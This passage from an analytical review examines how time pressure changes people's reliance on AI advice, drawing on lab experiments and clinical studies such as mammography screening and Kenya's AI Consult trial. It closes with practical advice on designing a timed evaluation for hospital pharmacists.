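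Under the timer, judgment-first also added 14 seconds to each puzzle, while raising the score by 0.02 and lowering overreliance by 15 points. At these average speeds, a person would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with advice first and about 22 with judgment first, earning roughly 22 and 17 points. If a hospital can't add staff, its judgment-first users would have to rush each step to keep up, and the reduction in overreliance might disappear. A fair comparison would give both orders the same total time per case, which the logic-puzzle experiments didn't do.

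Mastrianni and colleagues add that asking people to decide first can make them accept less advice, right or wrong, and that users in earlier studies found such systems less useful. There are compromises between the two orders. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, compare constant advice with advice on demand and with advice that appears only if the person's first answer differs from the AI's. The last option would save time whenever the person and the AI agree.

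### Pathologists and military officers

Most of the participants so far were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. Rosbach and colleagues gave 28 pathology experts a task from their own field, estimating the percentage of cells in an image that are tumour cells. Each expert assessed 20 images alone and then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI was a working model, so its errors were real rather than planted by the researchers. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because those images came from datasets it had not been trained on.

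The researchers measured reliance as the distance an expert moved from their first estimate to their final one, divided by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. An expert who ignores the AI scores 0, and one who adopts its estimate scores 1. Average reliance was 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with one. If a pathologist first estimated 20% and the AI estimated 40%, these averages would give a final estimate of 29.6% without a time limit and 30.8% with one. The effect of time pressure was statistically significant, but in this example it changes the final estimate by only about one percentage point.

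A difference of one percentage point can still matter near a cut-off. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. About 7% of the estimates made with AI were harmful reversals, in which an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing wrong AI advice. These reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

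The finding about frequency is weak because it depends on few cases. Seven per cent of 560 estimates is about 39 reversals, or roughly 20 for each time condition. The study could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 10%. Some reversals may also not have been due to the AI. An expert who assesses the same image twice will sometimes give estimates on different sides of 25% by chance, and the study had no group that did the second round without the AI to show how often this happens.

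An evaluator who counts only harmful reversals would also miss cases in which the expert was wrong from the start and a wrong AI agreed, although the patient gets a wrong result either way. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a companion study, examines this false confirmation and whether time pressure makes it worse.

More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, so results from lay participants may not reliably predict how much specialists follow advice. Experts who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a user's confidence may not mean they checked the advice carefully.

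Salatino and colleagues tested 36 military cadets and officers in Brussels. The participants acted as drone operators and had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. They did this with or without an AI recommendation, which appeared after they had reviewed the scenario. They attacked in 96% of cases where an attack was clearly justified and 2% of those where it clearly wasn't. In morally difficult cases, with enemies present but civilians or infrastructure at risk, they attacked 60% of the time. The researchers report no significant effect of the time limit or the AI on these decisions.

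The officers felt slightly less responsible with the AI and with less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4. The researchers take this as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. But they didn't compare decisions after right and wrong advice, so the experiment didn't measure overreliance. Someone can feel slightly less responsible for a decision and still make it independently.

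The officers' results also don't include how often an officer failed to answer in time, which is an important part of joint error. When this happened, the next case began automatically. With a limit of 4 seconds, it could have happened often.

### When people take longer and still follow wrong advice

People might be more careful when the stakes are higher. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 online participants looked for a fictional bone disease in pictures of computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of the 40 pictures. Johnson set no time limit but recorded how long each decision took.

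For one group, the disease was mild and participants earned a £1.50 bonus for reaching 75% accuracy. For the other, it was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50 for reaching 90%. With the AI, the second group took significantly longer to decide but also followed significantly more of its wrong advice, and their overall accuracy was no better.

Johnson also looked at cases where a participant had been right alone and the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, the odds of keeping the right answer roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time. In the high-stakes group, the model multiplies that odds ratio by 0.32, which brings it to almost exactly 1. The estimates support the conclusion that extra time did not help people under high stakes, but not Johnson's stronger claim that they deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took.

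Johnson assigned the stakes at random but not the decision times, so difficult pictures may have caused both the long decisions and the errors. The groups were also small (24 and 28 people). Still, the result is a good reason not to use decision time as a substitute for measuring d. Reviewers who spend longer on each case may be checking more carefully, or they may be worried and unsure and end up trusting the AI.

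### A chatbot for 10 minutes or 30

Work with a language model often takes minutes rather than seconds. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. A company that had contaminated the water was offering a settlement. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay on whether to accept it, based on seven documents of varying quality. In a pilot without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average.

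Some participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, now an old model, for the first third of the time. Others could use it for the last third, throughout, or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and assessments of their trustworthiness, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

| When people had the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
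|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people did best if they had the chatbot from the start, and with 30 minutes they did best if they began without it. This resembles the ranking reversal between systems A and B, but it comes from real people and concerns when they had the chatbot rather than which chatbot they used. An office that allows 10 minutes would therefore introduce the chatbot at the wrong time if it relied on a 30-minute trial.

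The evidence for some parts of the reversal is stronger than for others. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored significantly higher than those who got it late, but not significantly higher than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, none of the differences between the groups' essay scores was significant. The strong result is that people who began alone gained much more from the additional 20 minutes (3 to 4 points) than people who began with the chatbot (about 1 point).

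The essays suggest why. In the 30-minute condition, people who had the chatbot throughout saw an average of 6.7 valid arguments in its answers, but their essays included only 4.4, counting those they thought of themselves. The essays of people without it included 5.1. People who had the chatbot throughout came up with almost no more arguments of their own in 30 minutes than the matching group did in 10, while those without it came up with about two more. This resembles anchoring, since people who started from the chatbot's answers seem to have stopped looking for arguments sooner. Stopping early mattered less with only 10 minutes, because there was little time to look further.

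The experiment is less informative about whether people catch errors. The chatbot had all of the documents, and the researchers found no cases in their own tests where it misrepresented them. A high essay score therefore shows that people used mostly reliable help well, but not that they would have noticed a false claim.

### Where the experiments agree and what they leave open

The most consistent finding is that people who see the advice first catch fewer of its errors under time pressure. The experiments with student predictions, uncrewed vehicles and the second set of logic puzzles all support this. Three other results showed no significant change: the first logic-puzzle experiment, the count of harmful reversals in pathology, and the test of a simulated face-recognition aid in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. These are weak evidence against the finding,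 because participants' habits made the conditions hard to compare in the logic-puzzle experiment and the other two had few errors to count. The student-prediction results for natural errors are a more serious challenge, because people caught so few of those errors that a few extra seconds made little difference.

The experiments gave mixed results on whether AI protects people from the effects of hurrying. It seemed to protect the pathologists, the people solving logic puzzles in the second experiment, and luggage screeners who inspected the image first. It did not protect screeners who saw the advice first. One possible reason is how much time people had, since someone with 4.5 seconds may have to choose between reading the advice and looking at the bag. Nobody has tested this by running one task across the whole range of time limits from a few seconds to a minute.

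A meta-analysis that Johnson cites suggests another reason. It pooled 106 experiments on human-AI teams, without focusing on time pressure. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Time pressure can move a job from the first situation towards the second, because people do worse when hurried, while the AI's answers stay the same. In the logic puzzles, people alone scored 0.66 without the timer and 0.51 with it, against the AI's 0.70. Hurried people with the AI's advice scored 0.74, although the meta-analysis suggests they should have scored below 0.70. The luggage screeners mostly did score below their software. The puzzle AI gave a reason that people could check against rules on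 the screen, which may have made its errors unusually easy to find. If so, the result would apply to software that cites a lab value but not to software that only displays a risk score.

One limitation is that nobody in the student-prediction, logic-puzzle or two-step experiments was an expert in the task, as Mastrianni and colleagues note. Their own study tested 35 medical providers under time limits. Experts' knowledge should help them catch errors, but they also have routines and a workload that an online session doesn't reproduce.

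The AI's error rates may be an even bigger limitation. Its advice was wrong in 42% of the student-prediction cases, wrong or second-best in 40% of the logic puzzles, and wrong for 30% of the pictures of creatures. People who see that many errors have good reason to keep checking. Salatino and colleagues cite earlier work that links more reliable automation to more overreliance, so people may catch a smaller share of errors when an AI is wrong in only 5% of cases.

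The largest gap in the evidence is how time pressure affects wrongful override, the rejection of correct advice. In the student-prediction experiment, people disagreed with the AI's unaltered predictions about equally often at every time limit. This suggests that the rate of wrongful override, f, may not change much, but those predictions included both right and wrong ones. Even a small change would matter for an accurate system. If an AI errs on 5% of cases, raising f by one percentage point adds as many errors as a 19-point fall in the catch rate, which is the full drop that Rastogi and colleagues found between 25 seconds and 10.

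## What clinical studies show about speed and error

Clinical studies of AI test people trained for the task, unlike most of the experiments on time pressure. But most clinical studies set no time limit and instead record how long clinicians take. Such a study can show that clinicians got faster and that their errors changed, but not that one change caused the other.

### Mammograms read in 13 seconds instead of 21

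In a reader study, clinicians interpret stored cases whose diagnoses the researchers already know. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom received a breast cancer diagnosis within two years. Two radiologists read each woman's images separately, and if either saw something suspicious, two of the study's three radiologists discussed whether to recall her. They did all of this first without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI's scores and marks on the screen. The radiologists timed themselves with a stopwatch.

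| | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 379 | 307 | 284 | 261 |
| Healthy women cleared, out of 379 | 255 | 326 | 364 |
| Right decisions, all women | 74.1% | 80.5% | 82.5% |
| Mean time for a double reading | 21 seconds | 13 seconds | |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues report that, in relative terms, sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell by 7% and specificity (the share of healthy women cleared) rose by 28%. In percentage points, sensitivity fell by 6 and specificity rose by 19. Joint error therefore fell from 25.9% to 19.5%, even though the radiologists found 23 fewer cancers.

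Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the women have cancer. In the study, AI brought 71 fewer false alarms and 23 more missed cancers, so it did more harm than good if a missed cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. If only 6 women in 1,000 had cancer, as in a typical screening programme, the same rates would mean about 500 fewer false alarms for each extra missed cancer. That figure is unrealistically high, because radiologists in ordinary screening had already cleared 98% of these same healthy women, so AI would have had few false alarms to remove. The study's radiologists were probably more suspicious because so many of the images showed cancer.

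The AI's settings explain the missed cancers at least as well as faster reading does. The researchers used a threshold that matched the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. At that threshold, the AI found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the study's radiologists, whose results moved towards the AI's on both measures when they used it. The session with AI always came second, so the radiologists may have read faster partly because they had seen the images before. A session with a 13-second limit and no AI would have shown how much of the drop in cancer detection came from speed.

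AI doesn't always make reading faster. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reading times rose from 63 to 72 seconds with AI. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes another in which times barely changed (146 seconds without AI and 149 with it), while sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. The times differ so much partly because the studies timed different work. In the 13-second study, timing stopped when readers decided whether to flag the images, before they described any findings, and they had no older images to compare. A 13-second limit would be impossible to meet in a test of the whole job.

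### Who follows the AI's false alarms

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), radiologists judged mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. The experiment did not compare fast reading with slow, so it is evidence of overreliance but not of any effect of speed. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues note that less experienced radiologists are more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

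*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) measured both reading time and the effect of false alarms. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, on 20 brain scans. The AI had marked at least one harmless spot on ten of the scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans came with AI in the first session and the other half in the second, so practice is a less likely explanation for the results than in the mammogram study.

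| Readers (three in each group) | Mean time without AI | Mean time with AI | False AI findings rated "certainly not present", without AI | The same, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology residents | 228 seconds | 164 seconds | 63% | 23% |
| Certified radiologists | 157 seconds | 126 seconds | 60% | 47% |
| Certified neuroradiologists | 154 seconds | 118 seconds | 63% | 63% |

All three groups saved 19% to 28% of their time, but only the residents became significantly more suspicious of the harmless spots. With AI, they also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of 30 false findings, compared with 9 without it. The neuroradiologists saved nearly a quarter of their time and showed no sign of being misled. The evidence is weak because each group had only three people, but it suggests that a fall in reading time is a poor measure of how carelessly people check.

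The residents also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, but this drop could be due to chance. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% and specificity stayed at 79%.

The set-up probably encouraged readers to follow the AI. Before the test, the researchers showed them five examples of correct AI findings to build trust and told them to look at the AI's marks first. The researchers also chose scans based on the AI's correct and incorrect marks, not on aneurysms it had missed. Many readers assumed the software would miss very little, so a test with missed aneurysms might have made the faster reading look worse.

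More time would not prevent every unnecessary follow-up. Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. An evaluator who saw only the final recommendation would count this as overreliance, although the radiologist had checked the finding and rightly doubted it.

### Trauma decisions against a countdown

Mastrianni and colleagues set a time limit. They turned 12 real cases of injured children into short videos in which a voice reported the findings of the ambulance crew and the examining clinician. Thirty-four surgeons, emergency physicians and other providers decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. They could answer at any point until 30 seconds after the report ended, which gave them about two minutes in all. The researchers based the 30 seconds on a pilot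 with four people, not on measurements of real trauma care.

Providers saw some cases without AI, some with a display that summarised the findings as they came in, and some with that display plus a recommendation at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong. With recommendations, 64% of the final answers providers gave during the report and 68% of those they gave afterwards were right, compared with 56% and 55% without AI. The summary alone brought no significant improvement. Providers took no longer with the AI, and only 8 of 816 decisions ran out of time.

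The recommendations can explain only part of the gain, because many came too late. In 134 of 408 decisions, the provider had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Providers who saw a correct recommendation after choosing a wrong answer switched in 15 of 66 cases, and those who saw a wrong recommendation after choosing the correct answer switched in 2 of 31. Together, these switches raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, roughly a third of the difference between providers with and without AI. The summary on the same display and chance may both have contributed to the rest.

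When a wrong recommendation appeared in time, 36 of 71 final decisions were still right, so d was about 51% with up to 30 seconds to check. When the recommendation was right, 71 of 203 decisions ended in a wrong answer or none, so f was about 35%. Providers would have made fewer errors by accepting every recommendation they saw. Most of the wrongful overrides came from providers who had already answered and didn't change their minds, which is consistent with anchoring on their own initial judgment.

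In a real emergency, the AI receives most of the information at the same time as the team or later. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that an early recommendation is therefore less accurate, while a late one may arrive after the team has acted. About half of the first answers in the experiment came before the provider had heard any physical examination findings. Offline tests that give the AI the complete record would miss this problem, because the AI's accuracy at the end of the case matters little if the team has already made the decision.

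### A diagnostic assistant that listens to the consultation

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how long consultations lasted but did not set a fixed length. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of these, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The average consultation lasted 364 seconds with the assistant and 329 without it, an increase of 10.7%.

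Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was on the list in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without. The first diagnosis listed was correct in 57.0% and 47.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians had no reference books or search engines in either condition, so the benefit is probably smaller for doctors who normally look things up. At least one author was affiliated with the company that made the assistant.

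The study measured overreliance unusually well because the AI also ran in the background of consultations without AI assistance, where physicians couldn't see its suggestions. When the AI was wrong and visible, the physician's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 29 of 51 cases (57%). When it was wrong and hidden, the diagnosis still matched in 19 of 47 cases (40%), because the same cases were misleading for both physicians and the AI. Without the hidden comparison, an evaluator might have attributed the whole 57% to the AI's influence. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% interval −3 to 37), so the study suggests overreliance but doesn't establish it.

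The published counts also give rough values for the joint error formula. When physicians could see the AI's output, their first diagnosis was right in about 6 of the 51 cases where the AI was wrong (d ≈ 0.12) and wrong in 16 of the 89 cases where the AI was right (f ≈ 0.18). Without seeing the AI's output, they were right in about 14 of the 47 cases it got wrong. Seeing the output therefore seems to have led them to miss some diagnoses they would have made alone, though it helped them more often on cases the AI got right. By this count, accepting the AI's suggestion every time would have been more accurate than the physicians' first diagnosis, but the AI could rate several diagnoses as likely while the physicians had to put one first.

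AI seemed to help most with hard cases and to do slight harm with the easiest ones, but the way the researchers defined difficulty weakens the evidence for this pattern. They called a case hard if physicians without AI got it wrong, which includes cases where those physicians were merely unlucky. If physicians with AI do better on those cases, the improvement is credited to AI. Still, the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so an ordinary clinic with easier ones shouldn't expect a gain of 12 points.

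### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult is a decision-support tool for clinical officers, who train for three years in clinical medicine and provide much of Kenya's primary care. It is built into the electronic patient record of Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Whenever an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews it. The tool displays a green tick, a yellow bell the officer can open, or a red warning the officer must acknowledge. The system is judgment-first because the officer writes an entry before seeing the AI's response to it.

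Two large studies of the tool took place in 2025, one directly after the other. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 39,849 visits, run by Penda and OpenAI in partnership. Half of the officers at each clinic got the tool. Physicians who didn't know which officers had it rated the records of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI. Per 100 visits, that is about 5.5 fewer with a diagnostic error and 7.2 fewer with a treatment error. Two physicians rating the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it.

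The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, was a randomised trial designed to test whether patients did better when clinicians had AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failure included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI, a difference that was not significant.

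The raw rates make the tool look slightly harmful, but the adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. The direction probably changes because the two groups of officers saw different proportions of their patients at each clinic. One clinic accounted for 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so its results make a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

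Reviewers in the trial did rate records higher with AI, with about 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. One explanation for the gap between records and outcomes is that many primary care patients get better without much treatment, as trial co-author Alastair Denniston suggests in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Another is that the officers could copy the AI's text into their notes, which can improve a record more than it improves care. The researchers found no clear improvement in the specific decisions they counted, such as correct antibiotic use and starting treatment for high blood pressure. The records are therefore weaker evidence of better decisions than the ratings alone suggest.

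### Longer visits and ignored warnings

The two studies differ on whether AI Consult lengthens visits. In the first, officers spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with AI and 13.0 without. At those rates, an officer who could see only one patient at a time would see about 29 patients in an eight-hour shift instead of 37. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, and a later analysis put the difference at no more than about a minute.

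Some of the disagreement may come from how each study measured a visit. Practice could also have contributed, since the trial began in the same network four days after the first study ended. Korom and colleagues found that officers with the tool learned to avoid its warnings. The share of their visits in which the first check of any part of the record gave a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. If some of these officers then joined the trial's group without AI, what they had learned would make the two groups more alike.

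In the first study, the extra time was concentrated in visits where the AI ran many checks, and those visits also had the largest reduction in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest that officers spent the time responding to the AI and that quality trades off against time. This is plausible, but an officer who responds to a warning by editing the record also triggers another check, so the number of checks partly results from careful work. The study can't show what would have happened if those officers had only 13 minutes.

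Both studies found that officers left many warnings unresolved. Korom and colleagues counted the visits that still had a red warning at the end. The AI ran in the background for officers without the tool, and about 40% of their visits would have ended with a red warning. For officers who could see the warnings, the figure was almost as high in the first weeks but later fell to 20%, after Penda made the software faster, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% afterwards.

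When Penda's staff watched officers at work, they found that the tool had become much slower as more officers used it at once, which tests before the launch had not revealed. Engineers reduced the average response time to under three seconds. Penda had also tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back. For the same reason, Penda considered a fast response more important than the better answers of slower reasoning models, a choice that an evaluator comparing models offline would have had no reason to make.

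A correct warning can't prevent an error if nobody sees it in time. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the AI produced several red warnings. The warnings did not yet appear reliably, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the officer saw them.

However, an unresolved warning does not always mean that the decision was wrong. Physicians found an important diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of visits that ended in green. The warnings are therefore informative, but pressing staff to clear every one could replace some right decisions with wrong ones.

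For the trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5% of the warnings fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered 716 of the officers' responses unjustified. Since officers ignored only 232 warnings, at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from officers who had followed some or all of the advice. An evaluator who counts only ignored warnings would therefore miss most of the unjustified responses. Agweyu and colleagues do not report how long officers spent on each warning, so we can't tell how many of these responses were due to hurry.

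### Less work without faster reading

The Swedish screening trial MASAI, in which workload fell by 44%, now has its final results. The main concern about reading less is that more cancers will go unnoticed until they cause symptoms. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 82 cancers compared with 93.

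Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The evidence that interval cancers did not increase is weaker than it appears from the raw numbers. The trial aimed to rule out a rise of 20% or more and did so narrowly, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

MASAI saved work mainly by dropping second readings. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, the AI scored each one from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 got two readings, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. If a tenth of mammograms score 10, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. This accounts for the whole saving even if radiologists spent as long as usual on each image. MASAI is good evidence that AI can safely replace many second readings, but it doesn't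 show whether a radiologist could read safely at twice the speed.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), a German study of ordinary screening, recorded reading times only for images read with AI. It compared 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with AI support to 201,079 women whose radiologists did not use it. The radiologists chose when to use AI, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustment. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled about the same share of women in both groups.

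The median reading time was 16 seconds for images the AI had labelled normal and 30 seconds for images it had left unlabelled. As in the hospital logs of chest X-rays, readings were quickest when the AI had found nothing. Those images may also have been easier to read, and without times from the group that had no AI, the study can't show that the label made anyone faster. The radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 images labelled normal. At the mean of 39 seconds per reading, and with one reading per woman, that is about 84 hours of reading for each cancer found, which helps explain why people might stop looking carefully.

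The same software displayed a warning when a radiologist was about to clear a mammogram that the AI had rated highly suspicious. The median time for these images was 99 seconds, so radiologists seem to have stopped to think. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The warnings appeared for fewer than 1% of women, so an extra 69 seconds on each would add only about 0.6 seconds to the average reading. A judgment-first system can therefore add little reading time if its warnings are this rare. But the study doesn't establish how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were right, because women who were not recalled had no further tests at that stage.

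### Applying a live result to a busier site

These studies handled time in quite different ways:

| Study | What determined the pace | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | The readers | 21 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Kim and colleagues (aneurysms) | The readers | 179 seconds | 136 seconds |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | A countdown | No significant difference | No significant difference |
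| Cusacovich and colleagues | The physicians | 329 seconds | 364 seconds |
| Korom and colleagues | Work at the clinics | 13.0 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Work at the clinics | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Eisemann and colleagues | Work at the screening sites | Not measured | 16 to 99 seconds |

Unlike the pathology experiment, none of these studies assigned clinicians different amounts of time for the same task. Each describes performance at one pace, or at whatever pace the clinicians chose, so none shows how much checking changes with the time available.

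A live trial is still the best test of how a tool performs at the trial site's usual pace, because it includes the interruptions, queues and slow software that a laboratory leaves out. A manager at one of Penda's clinics can apply the trial's results fairly directly as long as the workload stays similar. A manager elsewhere who allows six minutes per patient can't do the same, because officers there might skip the warnings, or read them and fall behind.

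Even a single site has busy and quiet hours, so a live trial could show whether an AI tool's effect changes with the pace of work. Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the effect of AI Consult varied with the time of the visit. But the trial had only 196 treatment failures in total, too few to detect anything but a large difference between subgroups. An evening visit is also not necessarily hurried, so the length of the queue when each patient arrived would be a better measure of pace.

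Cusacovich and colleagues measured how busy each physician was by counting the consultations they had completed in the previous two hours. They estimated that AI's advantage, measured as an odds ratio, was about half as large when that count was one standard deviation higher. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of about four fifths to an increase of a tenth, which includes no change. The physicians also worked from home and chose when to be busy.

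## Designing and running a timed trial

An evaluator who needs to know the joint error at a particular pace will usually have to run a trial, because few published studies test the same professional task at several speeds. In an invented example, three hospital pharmacists decide whether to approve or hold medication orders, and together they now handle 300 an hour without AI. The hospital wants to add an AI that recommends a decision on each order, and expects them to handle 450 an hour with it. If each pharmacist has 50 usable minutes an hour and some of that is kept as slack for irregular arrivals, they have 24 seconds per order now and would have 16 with the AI. In the busiest hours 900 orders would arrive, leaving 8 seconds for each.

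### Write the claim and the ceiling first

The evaluator should first write down the claim the trial will test. Here the claim is that pharmacists with the AI and 16 seconds per order will get at most 5% of orders wrong or late. Without a written claim, an evaluator who dislikes the result at 16 seconds can report the one at 24 seconds instead. The claim must also state what happens to an order when time runs out, since this changes the joint error. In this hospital the order waits and counts as late.

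The ceiling should come from what the hospital can accept rather than from what the AI is likely to achieve. Suppose an audit found that about 6% of the pharmacists' current decisions are wrong or late, and the hospital will buy the AI only if it lowers that share by at least one percentage point. The ceiling is then 5%. If approving a dangerous order is much worse than holding a harmless one, dangerous approvals should have a separate, lower ceiling.

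### Recruit the people who will use it

The participants should be people who will do the work, including new staff, night staff and people who dislike the software. Volunteers will probably be keener on AI than their colleagues.

The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) is guidance on testing whether people can use a device safely. In it, the FDA tells manufacturers not to use their own employees as participants, except in rare cases, and to recruit at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. With 15 people, a problem that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of showing up at least once. Fifteen is a reasonable number for finding faults in a display but usually too few for measuring a catch rate.

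### Test people alone, the AI alone and both together

The trial needs at least three checking times: the time people are expected to have, the time they have in the busiest periods, and a longer time to show how many errors they can catch when less rushed. Adding a fourth tests the shape of the checking curve better. The hospital chooses 8, 16, 24 and 40 seconds.

At each of these times, the evaluator measures the pharmacists' error rate with and without the AI. Without the unaided rate, the evaluator can't tell whether a high error rate with the AI at 8 seconds is due to the AI or just to hurry. The evaluator also scores the AI alone on stored orders to see whether the pharmacists' checking lowers the error rate or raises it.

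Each pharmacist should work at only one pace, because habits from a fast session can carry over into a slow one, as they did in the first logic-puzzle experiment. The evaluator should assign the paces at random, because faster pharmacists would probably choose the faster pace. Each pharmacist can still work both with and without the AI, in separate sessions with different sets of orders, which removes differences in skill from the comparison. Half of them should start with the AI and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

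### Choose how to impose the pace

With a hard cut-off, the software closes each order when its time is up. Everyone has the same limit on every order, which gives the cleanest estimate of the checking curve. In most jobs, though, people can spend less time on easy cases to leave more for hard ones.

A visible countdown without a cut-off is a gentler form of time pressure. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* used a 60-second timer that turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, then kept counting into negative numbers. People who answered before seeing the advice got another 20 seconds to reconsider. A trial with this kind of timer measures how people respond to a target rather than a deadline, so it suits workplaces that have only targets.

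The most realistic option is a queue, in which orders arrive at the planned rate and the pharmacist divides the time between them while the phone rings. The FDA wants simulated tests to include any surroundings that might affect use, such as dim lighting, multiple alarms, distractions and multi-tasking. Because pharmacists working through a queue spend longest on the hardest orders, the evaluator should compare groups by how fast orders arrived, not by how long each order took.

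I would expect most evaluators to need both a cut-off and a queue.

Cut-offs are better for estimating the checking curve. A shorter run with a queue then shows whether the result holds at the pace the hospital intends to use. If the two results differ, the one from the queue is the better guide.

In the example, the evaluator uses cut-offs inside one-hour sessions. Orders arrive at the real rate for one pharmacist, 150 an hour at the expected pace. Checking them takes up to 40 minutes of the hour, and phone calls and colleagues' questions fill much of the rest.

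### Sessions, practice and pay

A session should last as long as a real busy period, because people may check differently after an hour than after ten minutes. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings of screening mammograms in Norway. True and false positives both became less common further into a batch of images. Fatigue is only one possible reason, but a short test would miss the change whatever the cause.

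Participants should get the same training as real users. If most users will get none, the FDA says participants should get none either. It also advises against testing participants straight after training, because users forget some of their training over time. An hour's gap is enough for some devices, while others need a day or more.

The first few cases can affect how people treat the AI for the rest of the session. In the logic-puzzle experiments, Swaroop and colleagues made the AI's first two recommendations correct, because previous research had found that early mistakes make people distrust an AI. An evaluator who wants to know how staff will behave after months of use should instead give them a long practice period at their assigned pace, with the AI making errors at its real rate.

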